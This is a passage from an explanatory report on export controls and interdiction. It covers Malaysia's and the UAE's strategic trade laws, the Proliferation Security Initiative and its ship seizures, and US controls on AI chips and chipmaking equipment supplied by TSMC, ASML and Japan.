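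### The 2010 Iran sanctions act

Congress revived the idea of Group C in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, which became law in the summer of 2010. According to testimony by the Government Accountability Office, the president must designate a country as a "Destination of Diversion Concern" if it meets certain criteria. He must then require licences for certain American exports to that country, but he can avoid this in several ways, such as by determining that the United States should help the country improve its controls.

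This gave a lax government reason to cooperate, both to receive training and to avoid restrictions. It also gave an administration an easy way to avoid a quarrel. Brad Sherman, the Democrat who had introduced the provision in the House, wanted officials to use it vigorously. Ed Royce, a Republican who had helped negotiate the final text, complained that the Act as a whole contained "waiver after waiver".

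The Act came too late to have prompted either country's law, but it could still affect enforcement. The Emirates had passed its law three years earlier, and Malaysia's king had given his assent in June.

### Six years without a law in Malaysia

Malaysia's cabinet took up export controls on 5 October 2005, according to *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, a summary by the country's trade ministry. The summary begins with Resolution 1540 and describes Malaysia as obliged to set up such controls. The cabinet did not approve a bill until 26 March 2010.

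Leaked American cables show some of what happened in between. *EXBS* (2007), from the US Embassy in Kuala Lumpur, reports a course on identifying risky cargo and a legal workshop to help Malaysian officials draft the law. In the embassy's *Cable 09KUALALUMPUR463* (2009), a visiting American official asked about progress soon after the ambassador had raised the same concern with the trade minister. A trade ministry official named Rahman replied that the bill was with the attorney general's office and that the government wanted an effective licensing system that would not disrupt trade or burden companies.

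Another cable, which the New Zealand news site Scoop published as *Malaysia*, dates from January 2010. Zainol, a foreign ministry official, told the embassy that the bill was in its final stages but would not guess when the attorney general's office would finish with it. Malaysian authorities were apparently still holding a shipment that the United States said contained dual-use equipment. They had not yet decided whether it did.

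After that the bill moved quickly. The lower house passed it on 5 April, ten days after the cabinet approved it and a week before Prime Minister Najib Razak met Obama at the Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. The White House's *Readout of the President's Bilateral Meeting with Prime Minister Mohammed Najib* (2010) says that Obama congratulated him on the bill. According to The Borneo Post's *Malaysia and US agree to strengthen nuke treaty* (2010), Najib wrote on his blog that it was "Five years in the making". The upper house did not pass the bill until 6 May, and it received royal assent on 2 June.

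People disagreed at the time about whether the summit prompted the law. Sherman told his subcommittee that Malaysia had "reportedly" enacted it as a condition of Najib's invitation. The Malaysian government denied any connection, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*, thought Najib probably did not want to arrive without something to offer.

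The dates fit this last explanation best. Malaysia had been working on a law for years before anyone planned the summit, so the invitation cannot be why it wanted one. But a bill that had been with lawyers for so long probably would not have passed the cabinet and the lower house in ten days without a deadline. The evidence for a formal condition is much weaker, and Najib would have known without one that the bill would please his hosts.

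Najib also had an economic programme to promote, the New Economic Model, which he had announced at the end of March. He discussed it with Obama, along with investment, education and technology. Trade between Malaysia and the United States had been worth about $34 billion in 2009. At home, the Socialist Party of Malaysia called the meeting "submission" to the United States in *Najib's flirtation with imperialist US and his support for plot against Iran* (2010).

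### What the Malaysian law required

Malaysia's law was much tougher than the Emirati one. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) requires a permit to export, transship or bring in transit any item on the government's strategic list, and applicants must state how the buyer will use it. The minister can also name restricted buyers, who can receive goods only under a special permit, and prohibited buyers, who cannot receive any item the Act covers, whether or not it is on the list.

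Under Malaysia's catch-all control, an exporter who knows, or has reason to believe, that an unlisted item may help someone make or deliver weapons of mass destruction must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it. The authorities then decide whether to allow the export, and can require a permit. Malaysia used this provision in 2025 to control AI chips.

Under Malaysia's export control law, a person who deliberately exports listed goods other than arms without a permit faces at least ten years in prison, a fine of at least 10 million ringgit, or both. The minimum fine for a company is 20 million ringgit. Exporters who acted in ignorance still face half these penalties. If illegal exports of arms cause a death, the exporter can be sentenced to death. If this law had been in force and centrifuge parts had been on a control list, SCOPE would have faced a fine worth most of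 its order from the Khan network, even if its managers really had known nothing, so they would have had a strong reason to ask what the parts were for.

The bill also covered people like Urs Tinner, the Swiss consultant at SCOPE. It prohibited technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction and applied to offenders of any nationality, inside or outside Malaysia. Someone who sent controlled designs from one foreign country to another could break Malaysian law if the files passed through a computer in Malaysia. European governments had objected strongly when the United States claimed similar jurisdiction abroad in 1982.

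### Enforcement in the Emirates

By July 2010 the UAE had still not issued regulations under its law, although WAM had reported in 2007 that the cabinet would publish them within a month. Van Diepen told Congress that officials had drafted them and were waiting for senior approval. The office meant to oversee the law was still hiring. Meanwhile, the individual emirates' customs and police services handled enforcement. Sherman was particularly worried about Ras al-Khaimah, a small emirate close to Iran that had a lot of Iranian investment.

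Emirati officials were nevertheless stopping cargo. Besides the six operations in Otaiba's letter, they seized arms from a ship bound for Iran in the summer of 2009, under a UN resolution on North Korea. Otaiba said the government had closed dozens of companies involved in transshipping controlled goods, and one member of the subcommittee put the number at 40.

Van Diepen thought these actions mattered more than the missing regulations. Sherman was less impressed, and warned that Congress should not be "faked" into treating a statute as proof of good conduct. Van Diepen was right that a seizure does more harm to a smuggler than an unused law does, but someone has to know about a shipment before it can be stopped. The State Department usually told a government about a suspicious deal and asked it to investigate, much as American officials had warned West Germany about the VAX computers. A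 working licensing office can find suspicious deals that no intelligence agency has noticed, because exporters have to describe their deals in advance.

Smugglers were still using the Emirates. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office named the Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore among the main places through which Iran was illegally obtaining American military and dual-use goods. Between 2007 and 2009, American prosecutors had brought cases against at least 30 companies and people over Iranian procurement. The Emirates had more often closed companies than prosecuted them, which is quicker but may leave the owner free to register another company. According to Sherman, in late 2009 the British navy stopped a ship near Dubai that was carrying nuclear components from China for an Iranian company.

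The Emirates kept building its system for another decade. Janes' *UAE reveals export controls list* reports that the cabinet approved a list of controlled goods in 2020, as an annex to the 2007 law. The following year the president issued *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*, which, according to Legal Wires, took effect on 2 January 2022. A UAE government regulation makes a single Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation responsible for permits. The permits cover imports, which the 2007 law did not regulate, as well as movements between ports.

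### Enforcement in Malaysia

Malaysia took longer than the UAE to pass a law but put it into practice much faster. It issued the main regulations in 2010 and approved its first permits in 2011. The Strategic Trade Secretariat's *Updates on Malaysia's Strategic Trade Control* (2020) reports that by the end of 2019 officials had approved 22,350 permit applications, registered 603 companies and carried out 143 compliance evaluations. Specialist agencies for nuclear, communications and pharmaceutical goods shared the licensing work.

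In the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. officials from Departments of Energy, State, and Commerce celebrate 10 years* (2021), American officials praised Malaysia's technical experts and its cooperation with industry, and called the country a regional champion of strategic trade controls. They were speaking at an anniversary celebration for a system the United States had helped build, so they were unlikely to dwell on its failures.

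The permit figures show that thousands of ordinary transactions now go through a licensing office that did not exist when SCOPE was making centrifuge parts. They are much weaker evidence about smuggling, because smugglers do not usually apply for permits. Figures for prosecutions, refusals and seizures would be better evidence, but the secretariat's presentation does not include them.

Export control laws do not always stop companies from supplying weapons programmes. Van Diepen said that China had good export controls on paper, but that its companies were still selling far too much to such programmes after more than 20 years of American diplomacy and sanctions.

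### The cost to trading hubs

Rahman's worry about disrupting trade was reasonable. A port earns money by moving goods quickly, and inspections slow them down. The port also pays for the inspectors, while much of the benefit goes to countries that feel threatened by the final buyer. BIS had only one full-time export compliance officer in the Emirates when members of Congress were criticising the country for its empty offices.

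Licensing itself has probably been a modest burden for most Malaysian exporters, because most companies never need a permit. The Strategic Trade Secretariat (2024) put exports under the Act at 27.57 billion ringgit in 2023, or 1.93 per cent of the country's total. The figure excludes goods that only pass through Malaysian ports, where delays are likely to matter more.

A hub that tightens its controls also risks losing business to other hubs. Van Diepen said that smugglers had moved to the Emirates because other places had become stricter, and he expected them to move again as the Emirates cracked down. There was some evidence that smugglers pay attention to enforcement. A member of the subcommittee cited a 2006 case in which an Iranian agent reportedly gave up a plan to ship American military equipment through Istanbul because he expected trouble from the Turkish government. That was a success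 for Turkey, but Iran may still have received the equipment if the agent used another port.

American manufacturers had a similar complaint. Donald Manzullo, whose Illinois district made machine tools, told the hearing that the American share of the world market had fallen from 50 per cent to 7 per cent in 50 years, and blamed export controls for part of the loss. Van Diepen answered that controls do less commercial harm when more countries apply them, which was one reason the State Department promoted Resolution 1540. Likewise, Dubai and Malaysia's ports would lose less business by being strict if their competitors were strict too, but the resolution has no reliable way to ensure that their competitors are.

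## How the Proliferation Security Initiative stops cargo in transit

Export control laws let customs officers inspect cargo in port, but these laws are much less useful on the high seas, where normally only a ship's flag state has authority over it. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to help governments stop shipments connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or the missiles that could deliver them. More than 100 states have endorsed it. Participants stop most suspect cargo in port. Naval boardings, for which the initiative is best known, are very rare.

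### The *So San*

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate *Navarra*, acting on a tip from American intelligence, stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. The boarding party found, under sacks of cement, 15 short-range ballistic missiles from North Korea with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid for rocket engines (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*).

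The ship belonged to North Korea and was registered in Cambodia, though accounts differ on whether it was flying a Cambodian flag. The Spanish navy treated it as a ship without nationality, which any navy may board. Dunne, who used to run counter-proliferation policy at Britain's customs service, discusses the case in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2013), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Dunne doubts that lacking a nationality justified searching the hold, since that could hardly help show where the ship was registered.

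North Korea had sold the missiles to Yemen legally, so Spain and the United States had no legal ground to keep them, and the ship delivered them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), Yemen reportedly promised not to pass the missiles on or buy any more from North Korea. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2011), a Council on Foreign Relations paper, Belcher adds that Washington valued Yemen as a partner against terrorism. So a clear legal power to seize the missiles might not have changed the outcome.

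The law of the sea was little help in such cases. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty over the waters up to 12 nautical miles from its shore. Farther out, only its flag state has jurisdiction over a ship, and a foreign warship may not board it for suspected weapons trafficking without that state's consent. The convention allows boarding without consent in just a few situations, such as suspected piracy, slave trading or unauthorized broadcasting, or when the ship has no nationality.

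Boarding a ship lawfully did not give anyone the right to seize its cargo. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons did not make it a crime to trade in dual-use materials, so seizure usually depended on the domestic law of the state with jurisdiction. For North Korean missiles, seizure had no basis in international law until the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006 and 2009. Dunne points out that even then, nobody could seize such a cargo from a Cambodian ship unless Cambodia had written the sanctions into its own law.

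### A pledge instead of a treaty

American officials considered several ways to close the gap. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, apparently favoured boarding suspect ships without the flag state's permission, in the hope that this would become accepted practice. But other governments might have called such boardings an act of war. Amending the Convention on the Law of the Sea would have been slow, and might have reopened other parts of a treaty that had taken decades to negotiate. The United States was also in a weak position to ask for amendments because it had never ratified the Convention. According to Belcher, the administration therefore settled on a political pledge to make better use of existing powers.

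President Bush announced the Initiative in Krakow on 31 May 2003, before the details were settled, hoping to deter smugglers immediately. His officials had first approached Britain and Australia, then brought in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. They left out Russia and China, expecting the two countries to block a strong text or ignore it afterwards.

The eleven governments argued over the wording for months. Many insisted that the Initiative must respect international law, and France wanted the text to mention international law more often. Bolton told the others that a non-binding text would be easy to change later, although he never intended to change it. He also said that any government that disliked the text could leave. None left, and he announced the principles on 4 September.

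Under the four principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative (2018), governments promise to stop shipments to and from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern", share information quickly, strengthen their laws where necessary, and take certain actions as far as national and international law allow. These include searching suspect ships that fly their own flag, inspecting suspicious cargo in their ports, and requiring suspect aircraft in their airspace to land. Governments promise only to "seriously consider" letting other governments board their ships.

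A government joins by publicly endorsing the principles. The Initiative has no secretariat and no budget of its own. An Operational Experts Group of 21 states plans the Initiative's activities and shares experience from real cases. In 2009 President Obama said he wanted to turn the Initiative into a "durable" institution, but four years later Dunne found little change, except that the United States had taken on more of the coordination.

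Exercises let officials from different countries practice working together. In the early ones, they mostly rehearsed naval boardings like that of the *So San*, and the US Navy led three of the four live exercises in 2012. Some members of the experts' group thought this naval focus distracted from more realistic cases. Dunne preferred a tabletop exercise for Gulf states in Dubai that year, in which officials worked through the legal and practical problems of stopping a container in port. Recent exercises have combined naval and port operations. In December 2025, experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for an exercise with naval operations off the Boso Peninsula and port operations in Tokyo Bay, according to AIDN's *APER Joint Statement* (2025).

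### From a tip to a seizure

An interdiction usually begins when one government learns that a cargo may be going to a weapons programme and tells another government that can stop it. The information has to identify the cargo, ideally well enough for customs officers to find the container on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. It also has to be convincing. Many governments can act on reasonable suspicion, but some customs services want evidence of an offence. If the goods turn out to be legal, the customs service may have to pay the costs of the delay. Dunne writes that this has made officials in many states reluctant to look for such cargoes.

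The two governments then have to work out who has jurisdiction, which depends on where the cargo is. The local government has jurisdiction over cargo in port. The vast majority of the Initiative's interdictions involve containers of dual-use goods that are about to leave a country or move from one ship to another. Goods waiting on the quay for a second ship are fairly easy to inspect. If the container stays on board while the ship calls at a port, officers have much less time to find it, and many countries let them remove it only if they have reasonable grounds to think it breaks UN sanctions.

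If the ship is on the high seas, the government with the intelligence normally asks the flag state for permission to board and search, and at the same time asks the ship's operator to divert to a friendly port. Dunne thinks diversion is nearly always better, because sailors may be unable to reach and open a particular container at sea, and the manifest is unlikely to reveal much. But few flag states have the legal power to order a ship into port, so diversion usually depends on the operator's agreement.

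The country that receives the ship also has to agree. Its customs officers unload and search the cargo under their own law. If the suspicion was right, they can seize the goods, but they will often try to return them to the country that exported them. That country usually has the best chance of prosecuting someone, since the exporter has probably broken its licensing rules or UN sanctions. The ship and crew can normally continue if the shipping company does not seem to have been involved.

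### The boarding agreements

Getting permission to board a ship through ordinary diplomatic channels can take longer than the ship needs to reach its destination. To speed this up, the United States has signed boarding agreements with eleven states. The Congressional Research Service lists Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands in 2004; Belize, Croatia and Cyprus in 2005; Malta and Mongolia in 2007; the Bahamas in 2008; and Antigua and Barbuda, and St Vincent and the Grenadines, in 2010. Nearly all of them have open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships.

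The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) sets out the procedure for boarding suspect ships. When American officers encounter a suspect commercial ship that claims to be from the Marshall Islands, they send the islands' maritime authority the ship's name, position and route, and explain their suspicion. The authority must acknowledge the request immediately and then answer it within four hours. It can refuse, search the ship with its own officers, search it jointly with the Americans, or let the Americans search it alone. If it misses the deadline, the Americans may board the ship, question the people on it and search it. The Congressional Research Service gives two hours as the typical limit in these agreements.

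If the Marshall Islands does not reply, the Americans may board and search the ship and question the people on it, but they need further permission to detain the ship or its cargo. The Marshall Islands has the first right to prosecute, and to dispose of seized goods under its own law, although it can waive its jurisdiction. The boarding party may use no more force than necessary, and a shipowner can claim compensation for an unjustified delay.

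The terms vary somewhat. The Marshall Islands accepts boarding parties from both the US Coast Guard and the US Navy. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* allows navy personnel to do the boarding only with advance notice and Bahamian approval.

Open registries earn money by attracting shipowners, so they had some reason to avoid an agreement that makes boardings easier. But the agreement required little of them, since they could still refuse boardings and did not need a navy to respond to a request. Access to American ports probably mattered too. In 2004, Panamanian ships brought the most tonnage into US ports, followed by Liberian ships. Shipowners might have registered their ships elsewhere if American officials had begun to distrust either flag. Signing was also good publicity. The shipping news site MarineLink carried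 an announcement that presented the agreement as a sign of Liberia's leadership in maritime safety and security.

Some people in the industry doubted that the Liberian agreement would change much. Taipei Times (2004) reported that shipping analysts believed the United States was already stopping and searching ships on the high seas whenever it liked. If they were right, the agreement mainly gave an existing practice a firmer legal basis.

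The Congressional Research Service cites a SIPRI estimate that ships under flags of convenience (those of open registries) accounted for over 70 per cent of reported sea transfers of destabilizing military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics over two decades. The figure may largely reflect how common foreign flags are, since more than 70 per cent of all commercial ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's. Even so, it shows why Washington wanted boarding agreements with the big registries. Cambodia, the *So San*'s flag state, has endorsed the principles but has not signed a boarding agreement.

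### Who has joined and who has not

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) lists 116 states, and the total was the same in December 2025. They include Yemen, which bought the *So San*'s missiles, as well as Libya and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia, which at first questioned whether the Initiative was legal, has also endorsed it.

China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa have not joined the initiative. The Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* notes that China and Pakistan have supplied technology to other countries' weapons or missile programmes in the past, and that several of the others are important in shipping or as regional powers. India has sent observers to the initiative's exercises.

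Russia joined on 31 May 2004, the Initiative's first anniversary. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Joins Proliferation Security Initiative*, it had held back because it doubted that stopping cargo in transit was compatible with international law. In October 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Italy withdrew Russia's invitation to a meeting of the experts' group in Rome. In TASS's *Moscow protests Italy’s move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting*, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, accused the United States and NATO of trying to use the Initiative for their own purposes. TASS reports that Russia suspended its participation that year, and it is no longer on the list of participants.

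Endorsing the Initiative does not guarantee help, since governments promise only what they are "able and willing" to do. Governments outside it sometimes help too, as Taiwan has. An anniversary statement by the Proliferation Security Initiative (2023) named artificial intelligence among the technologies that could make proliferation harder to stop. But the Initiative's principles apply only to goods connected with weapons of mass destruction, so a similar scheme for AI chips in general would need its own agreement.

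### The *BBC China*

The Initiative's most famous case came a month after the eleven governments agreed on the principles. In October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter registered in Antigua and Barbuda, left Dubai for Libya carrying the Khan network's Malaysian-made centrifuge parts.

The *BBC China* passed through the Suez Canal, where strict regulation can give officials an opportunity to delay a ship or find a reason to board it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nobody needed to board the ship at sea. The United States reportedly asked the German shipping company to send it to Taranto in southern Italy, and the company agreed. Italian authorities unloaded the centrifuge parts there. Dunne calls this a good example of a voluntary diversion because it worked without any order from the flag state, Antigua and Barbuda, which did not sign a boarding agreement until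 seven years later.

Some Bush administration officials presented the seizure as a success for the Initiative, but others said it was a separate operation. Belcher still counts it as the Initiative's best-known achievement. One reason to credit the Initiative is that the four governments that cooperated (the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy) were all founding members and had just spent months discussing how to carry out operations like this. But they already had the intelligence, and they could have asked a German company to divert its ship to an Italian port before the Initiative existed. The seizure was probably possible without the Initiative, though the Initiative may have sped up the arrangements.

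People also disagree about whether the seizure influenced Libya's announcement in December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programmes. American officials cited it as one reason. But Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March, so it was already considering a deal, and the lost parts were only a small fraction of its order. The seizure probably mattered mainly because it showed the Libyans how much the other side knew, which would have made it harder for them to keep part of the programme hidden while they bargained.

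### A ship that turned back

Permission from a flag state does not always lead to a boarding. In 2011 the United States suspected that the *Light*, a ship sailing from North Korea under the flag of Belize, was carrying illicit parts to Myanmar. Belize had signed a boarding agreement in 2005 and consented. According to Belcher, the United States decided not to board for political reasons, but the ship turned back to North Korea.

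So Myanmar did not receive the cargo, and the United States avoided a confrontation with a government that had said it would treat any action under the Initiative as an act of war. But nobody searched the ship, so nobody could confirm what it was carrying, and North Korea could send the cargo again by another route. That makes it hard to know whether to count the case as a success.

### Counting interdictions

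For a few years, American officials published totals. In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, credited the Initiative with 11 interdictions in the previous nine months. Robert Joseph, who had succeeded Bolton, said partners had worked together about two dozen times between April 2005 and April 2006 to stop transfers to weapons and missile programmes. In July 2006 he said the Initiative had helped stop more than 30 shipments, and that its successes included blocking exports to Iran's missile programme and heavy-water equipment for its nuclear programme. Officials later became reluctant to give numbers. Belcher's figure for 2011, more than two dozen, was no higher than Joseph's.

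These totals are hard to interpret because the participants have never agreed on what counts as an interdiction. The few official descriptions range from warning a manufacturer about a customer to following a ship at sea. Governments did such things before 2003, and some of the later cases would have happened without the Initiative. A higher total could also mean that smugglers were busier or that intelligence had improved. Most operations remain secret because publicity could expose a source or upset a partner. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many suspect shipments got through, so they cannot estimate a success rate.

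They can count endorsements, agreements and exercises, but these measure effort, and even the effort has been uneven. The United States hosted 11 of the 40 exercises in the first six years, according to the Arms Control Association. Dunne suggests asking how far the Initiative improves states' ability to stop a cargo when another government asks them to. The answer in 2013 was not encouraging, because many participants still had large gaps in their export control laws, and a programme that the experts' group had started in 2011 to share training and equipment had made no noticeable difference.

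### Criticisms and replies

Early critics saw the Initiative as a way for the Bush administration to bypass the United Nations. The participants in each operation decide for themselves which countries and companies are "of proliferation concern", and China and Russia feared that this would lead to a blockade of North Korea. The treatment of the *So San* can easily be cited as evidence of a double standard, since Washington let the missiles through partly because Yemen was a useful partner. Government ships and aircraft are exempt. In 2002, a Pakistani military plane reportedly collected missile cargo in North Korea, and nobody could lawfully have intercepted it under the Initiative.

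Defenders reply that a fixed list of targets would have been a mistake. The founders discussed one at length but wanted to be free to act against new buyers and companies not yet identified. Dunne adds that the target of an interdiction is a cargo, and that each government judges for itself whether the information it receives justifies stopping it, so no participant has to join an operation it disagrees with. This does less to reassure China, because the governments with the best intelligence still choose which cargoes to tell the others about.

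Countries including China, India, Indonesia and Malaysia questioned whether the Initiative was lawful. The participants promised in response to stay within existing law, which left them with the weaknesses the *So San* had exposed. The United States tried to include interdiction in Resolution 1540 in 2004, but the Security Council dropped the word after China objected. Later rules have addressed some of these weaknesses. A 2005 protocol to the main convention on crimes at sea requires its parties to criminalize transporting materials for weapons of mass destruction, and allows boardings with the flag state's consent. The Security Council has also adopted rules on interdicting weapons shipments to and from North Korea.

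The Arms Control Association recommends that more states ratify the protocol, which only 33 had done when it counted, and that the Security Council consider a separate resolution on interdiction. It also wants dedicated funding, partly to repay states for the cost of detaining ships, which is one reason customs services hesitate. Belcher thinks governments should keep the Initiative non-binding, because treaties take a long time to negotiate and often end up weaker. But Belcher wants the United States to ratify the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and senior American naval officers have said that staying out makes it harder to recruit partners.

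Former American officials who helped set up the Initiative defend its informality too. Their book, *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (National Institute Press, 2009), presents the Initiative as a model for international cooperation in other areas. They had firsthand knowledge and interviewed officials from partner governments, but they were assessing their own work.

Smugglers can also send cargo by air. Aircraft carried less than 1 per cent of world trade by volume in 2008 but 13 per cent by value, so they suit small, expensive parts. Nobody can search an aircraft in flight, and there is little time to act. But a country has more power over its airspace than any navy has on the high seas. It can refuse permission for a flight, insist that the aircraft land for inspection, or send fighters to force it down. In March 2011 Turkey allowed an Iranian cargo plane to fly to Syria only if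 it stopped at Diyarbakir, where officials seized small arms, ammunition and mortar shells. These were conventional weapons, so the case fell outside the Initiative, but the same method would work for missile parts.

Dunne considers interdictions on land comparatively straightforward, because customs officers can nearly always inspect goods at the border, but the government must still be willing to act. North Korea's only open land borders are with China and Russia, neither of which takes part in the Initiative. The United States has instead had to raise some cases with China directly, including North Korean flights to Iran through Chinese airspace.

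## Pressure on the states that supply AI chips and chipmaking machines

A small machine shop outside Kuala Lumpur could make centrifuge parts for the Khan network, but advanced AI chips can't be made in such a shop. A few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan carry out most of the steps in making them, nearly always with some American technology. The United States has used that technology as grounds for claiming control over chips and tools made abroad. Since 2023 it has also persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own exports, and by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to advance a bill that would force both governments to go further.

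### Who makes what

| Step | Main companies | Supplier state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older types | Netherlands; Japan |
| Etching, deposition and measuring machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |

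Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design, and it took about 70 per cent of worldwide foundry revenue in 2025. SK Hynix sold more than half of all high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and quickly supplies it with data.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which the most advanced factories need. Immersion machines are the next best, and use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and a film of water that sharpens the pattern. ASML is "by far the world's dominant supplier" of these too, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

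This gives Washington more leverage than it had over machine tools in the 1980s. Soviet shipyards could buy milling machines from France, Britain, Italy or West Germany as well as from Toshiba Machine, while a Chinese factory cut off from ASML has almost no other supplier. Chipmaking machines also need constant servicing by their makers, so a supplier keeps some control after the sale. In 1987 the United States could only threaten Toshiba's sales of unrelated goods such as televisions, but it can now claim jurisdiction over the controlled product itself because American technology went into making it.

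But the United States depends on these suppliers too. If it cut TSMC off from American equipment, it would also cut off most of Nvidia's production, so its threat to use this penalty, its harshest, is not very credible against the companies that matter most.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. No American company owns the design or handles the goods. American officials would still apply the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, in roughly this order:

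1. How was the chip made? The rule covers a chip that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that comes from a factory whose essential equipment is. TSMC's factories use American etching and deposition machines, so the chip qualifies.
2. What can it do? The chip has to meet the thresholds for advanced computing, which depend partly on its total processing performance (TPP). A simple processor from the same factory would fall outside this rule.
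3. Where is it going? The first version, in 2022, was mainly about China. The current one applies worldwide, and the November 2026 rule left that scope in place, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
4. Does this shipment need a licence? A chip can be subject to American rules and still move freely. A shipment to a German company in Germany would normally need no licence, but one to China would. So would one to a German subsidiary whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

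If TSMC shipped the chip to China without a licence, it would break American law even if it had complied with Taiwan's. The United States could then fine TSMC or stop American companies from supplying it. Other versions of the rule cover named companies, and since 2020 one has barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, without American permission.

### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

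In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, found a chip made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Outside researchers later estimated that Huawei had obtained at least 2 million of the chips.

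This is the closest modern counterpart to the Toshiba sales, because in both cases a controlled product left an allied supplier under a false description. Toshiba Machine, however, knew what it was selling and deceived the Japanese licensing officials. TSMC says it had not knowingly supplied Huawei since 2020, so it was apparently deceived itself, and the American controls failed because they relied on what foundries knew about their customers.

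*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, partly defends the foundries, explaining that they had great difficulty telling when a customer had misstated what a chip could do. One of its two authors used to be a lawyer at TSMC, but the point is reasonable, since a foundry may print a design without knowing what product it will go into. Still, TSMC had the chip's full layout, much more than Japanese officials had when they approved a milling machine from its paperwork. A large, powerful chip from a little-known designer could have prompted more questions.

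The case came to light faster than the Toshiba sales, though only after Huawei had received the chips, because anyone who could buy a Huawei processor could open it and examine it. Washington did not need a defector or a secret source, and TSMC did not spend a year denying the evidence.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by American rules. Huawei had been on the list since 2019, which left Washington few further restrictions to impose on it. The press reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. A new rule that made foundries responsible for checking their customers had a more lasting effect.

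### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office. The rule reverses the burden of proof for logic chips that foundries make with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process. BIS presumes that such a chip is a controlled AI chip unless someone it trusts shows that it is not.

According to CSIS, the evidence can come from an approved or authorized chip designer, an approved packaging company, or the foundry itself if it does the packaging. Packaging companies encase finished chips and connect them to other parts, such as memory, so they see something close to the final product. The evidence includes a count of the chip's transistors, which are tiny switches. BIS set the limit at roughly 30 billion to 40 billion, depending on whether the chip has high-bandwidth memory and when it is exported. Trusted designers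 had to be in Taiwan or a close American ally and could not be headquartered in China. Foundries also had to fill in a vetting form for each design customer and report regularly to BIS.

The rule covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI. If nobody suitable will vouch for a processor, its export may be refused even if its performance is well below the limit. CSIS also doubted that BIS had the staff to use all the information it requested, and called export controls "speed bumps" that buyers will always find a way around.

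Under the original rule, Chinese designers could not become trusted designers themselves, but they could hire an approved packaging company outside China to vouch for their chips, and CSIS advised them to do this. The November 2026 rule narrows such routes. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it has reduced the options for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. The same rule added Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries to those places, so the change also affects designers outside China. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of a designer's ultimate parent company can also matter.

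So TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, now does part of the work that a licensing office would do. This helps Washington, because TSMC has engineers who can understand a chip design and a strong reason to avoid a fine. But the company has to question its own customers and may lose those who don't want to answer.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

The United States could control Taiwanese chips largely through its own rules. For chipmaking machines, it first tried to get the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls.

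ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). After American lobbying, the Dutch government began withholding the necessary licence in 2019. When BIS restricted exports of American tools in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy DUV machines from ASML and other equipment from Tokyo Electron. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines on 1 September. Neither government named China as the target.

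That October the United States went further and claimed control over some older ASML machines if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. For almost a year, ASML needed US permission to sell these Dutch-made machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for them, and ASML began applying to it instead. The change tightened Dutch controls and gave the Dutch government back some authority over ASML.

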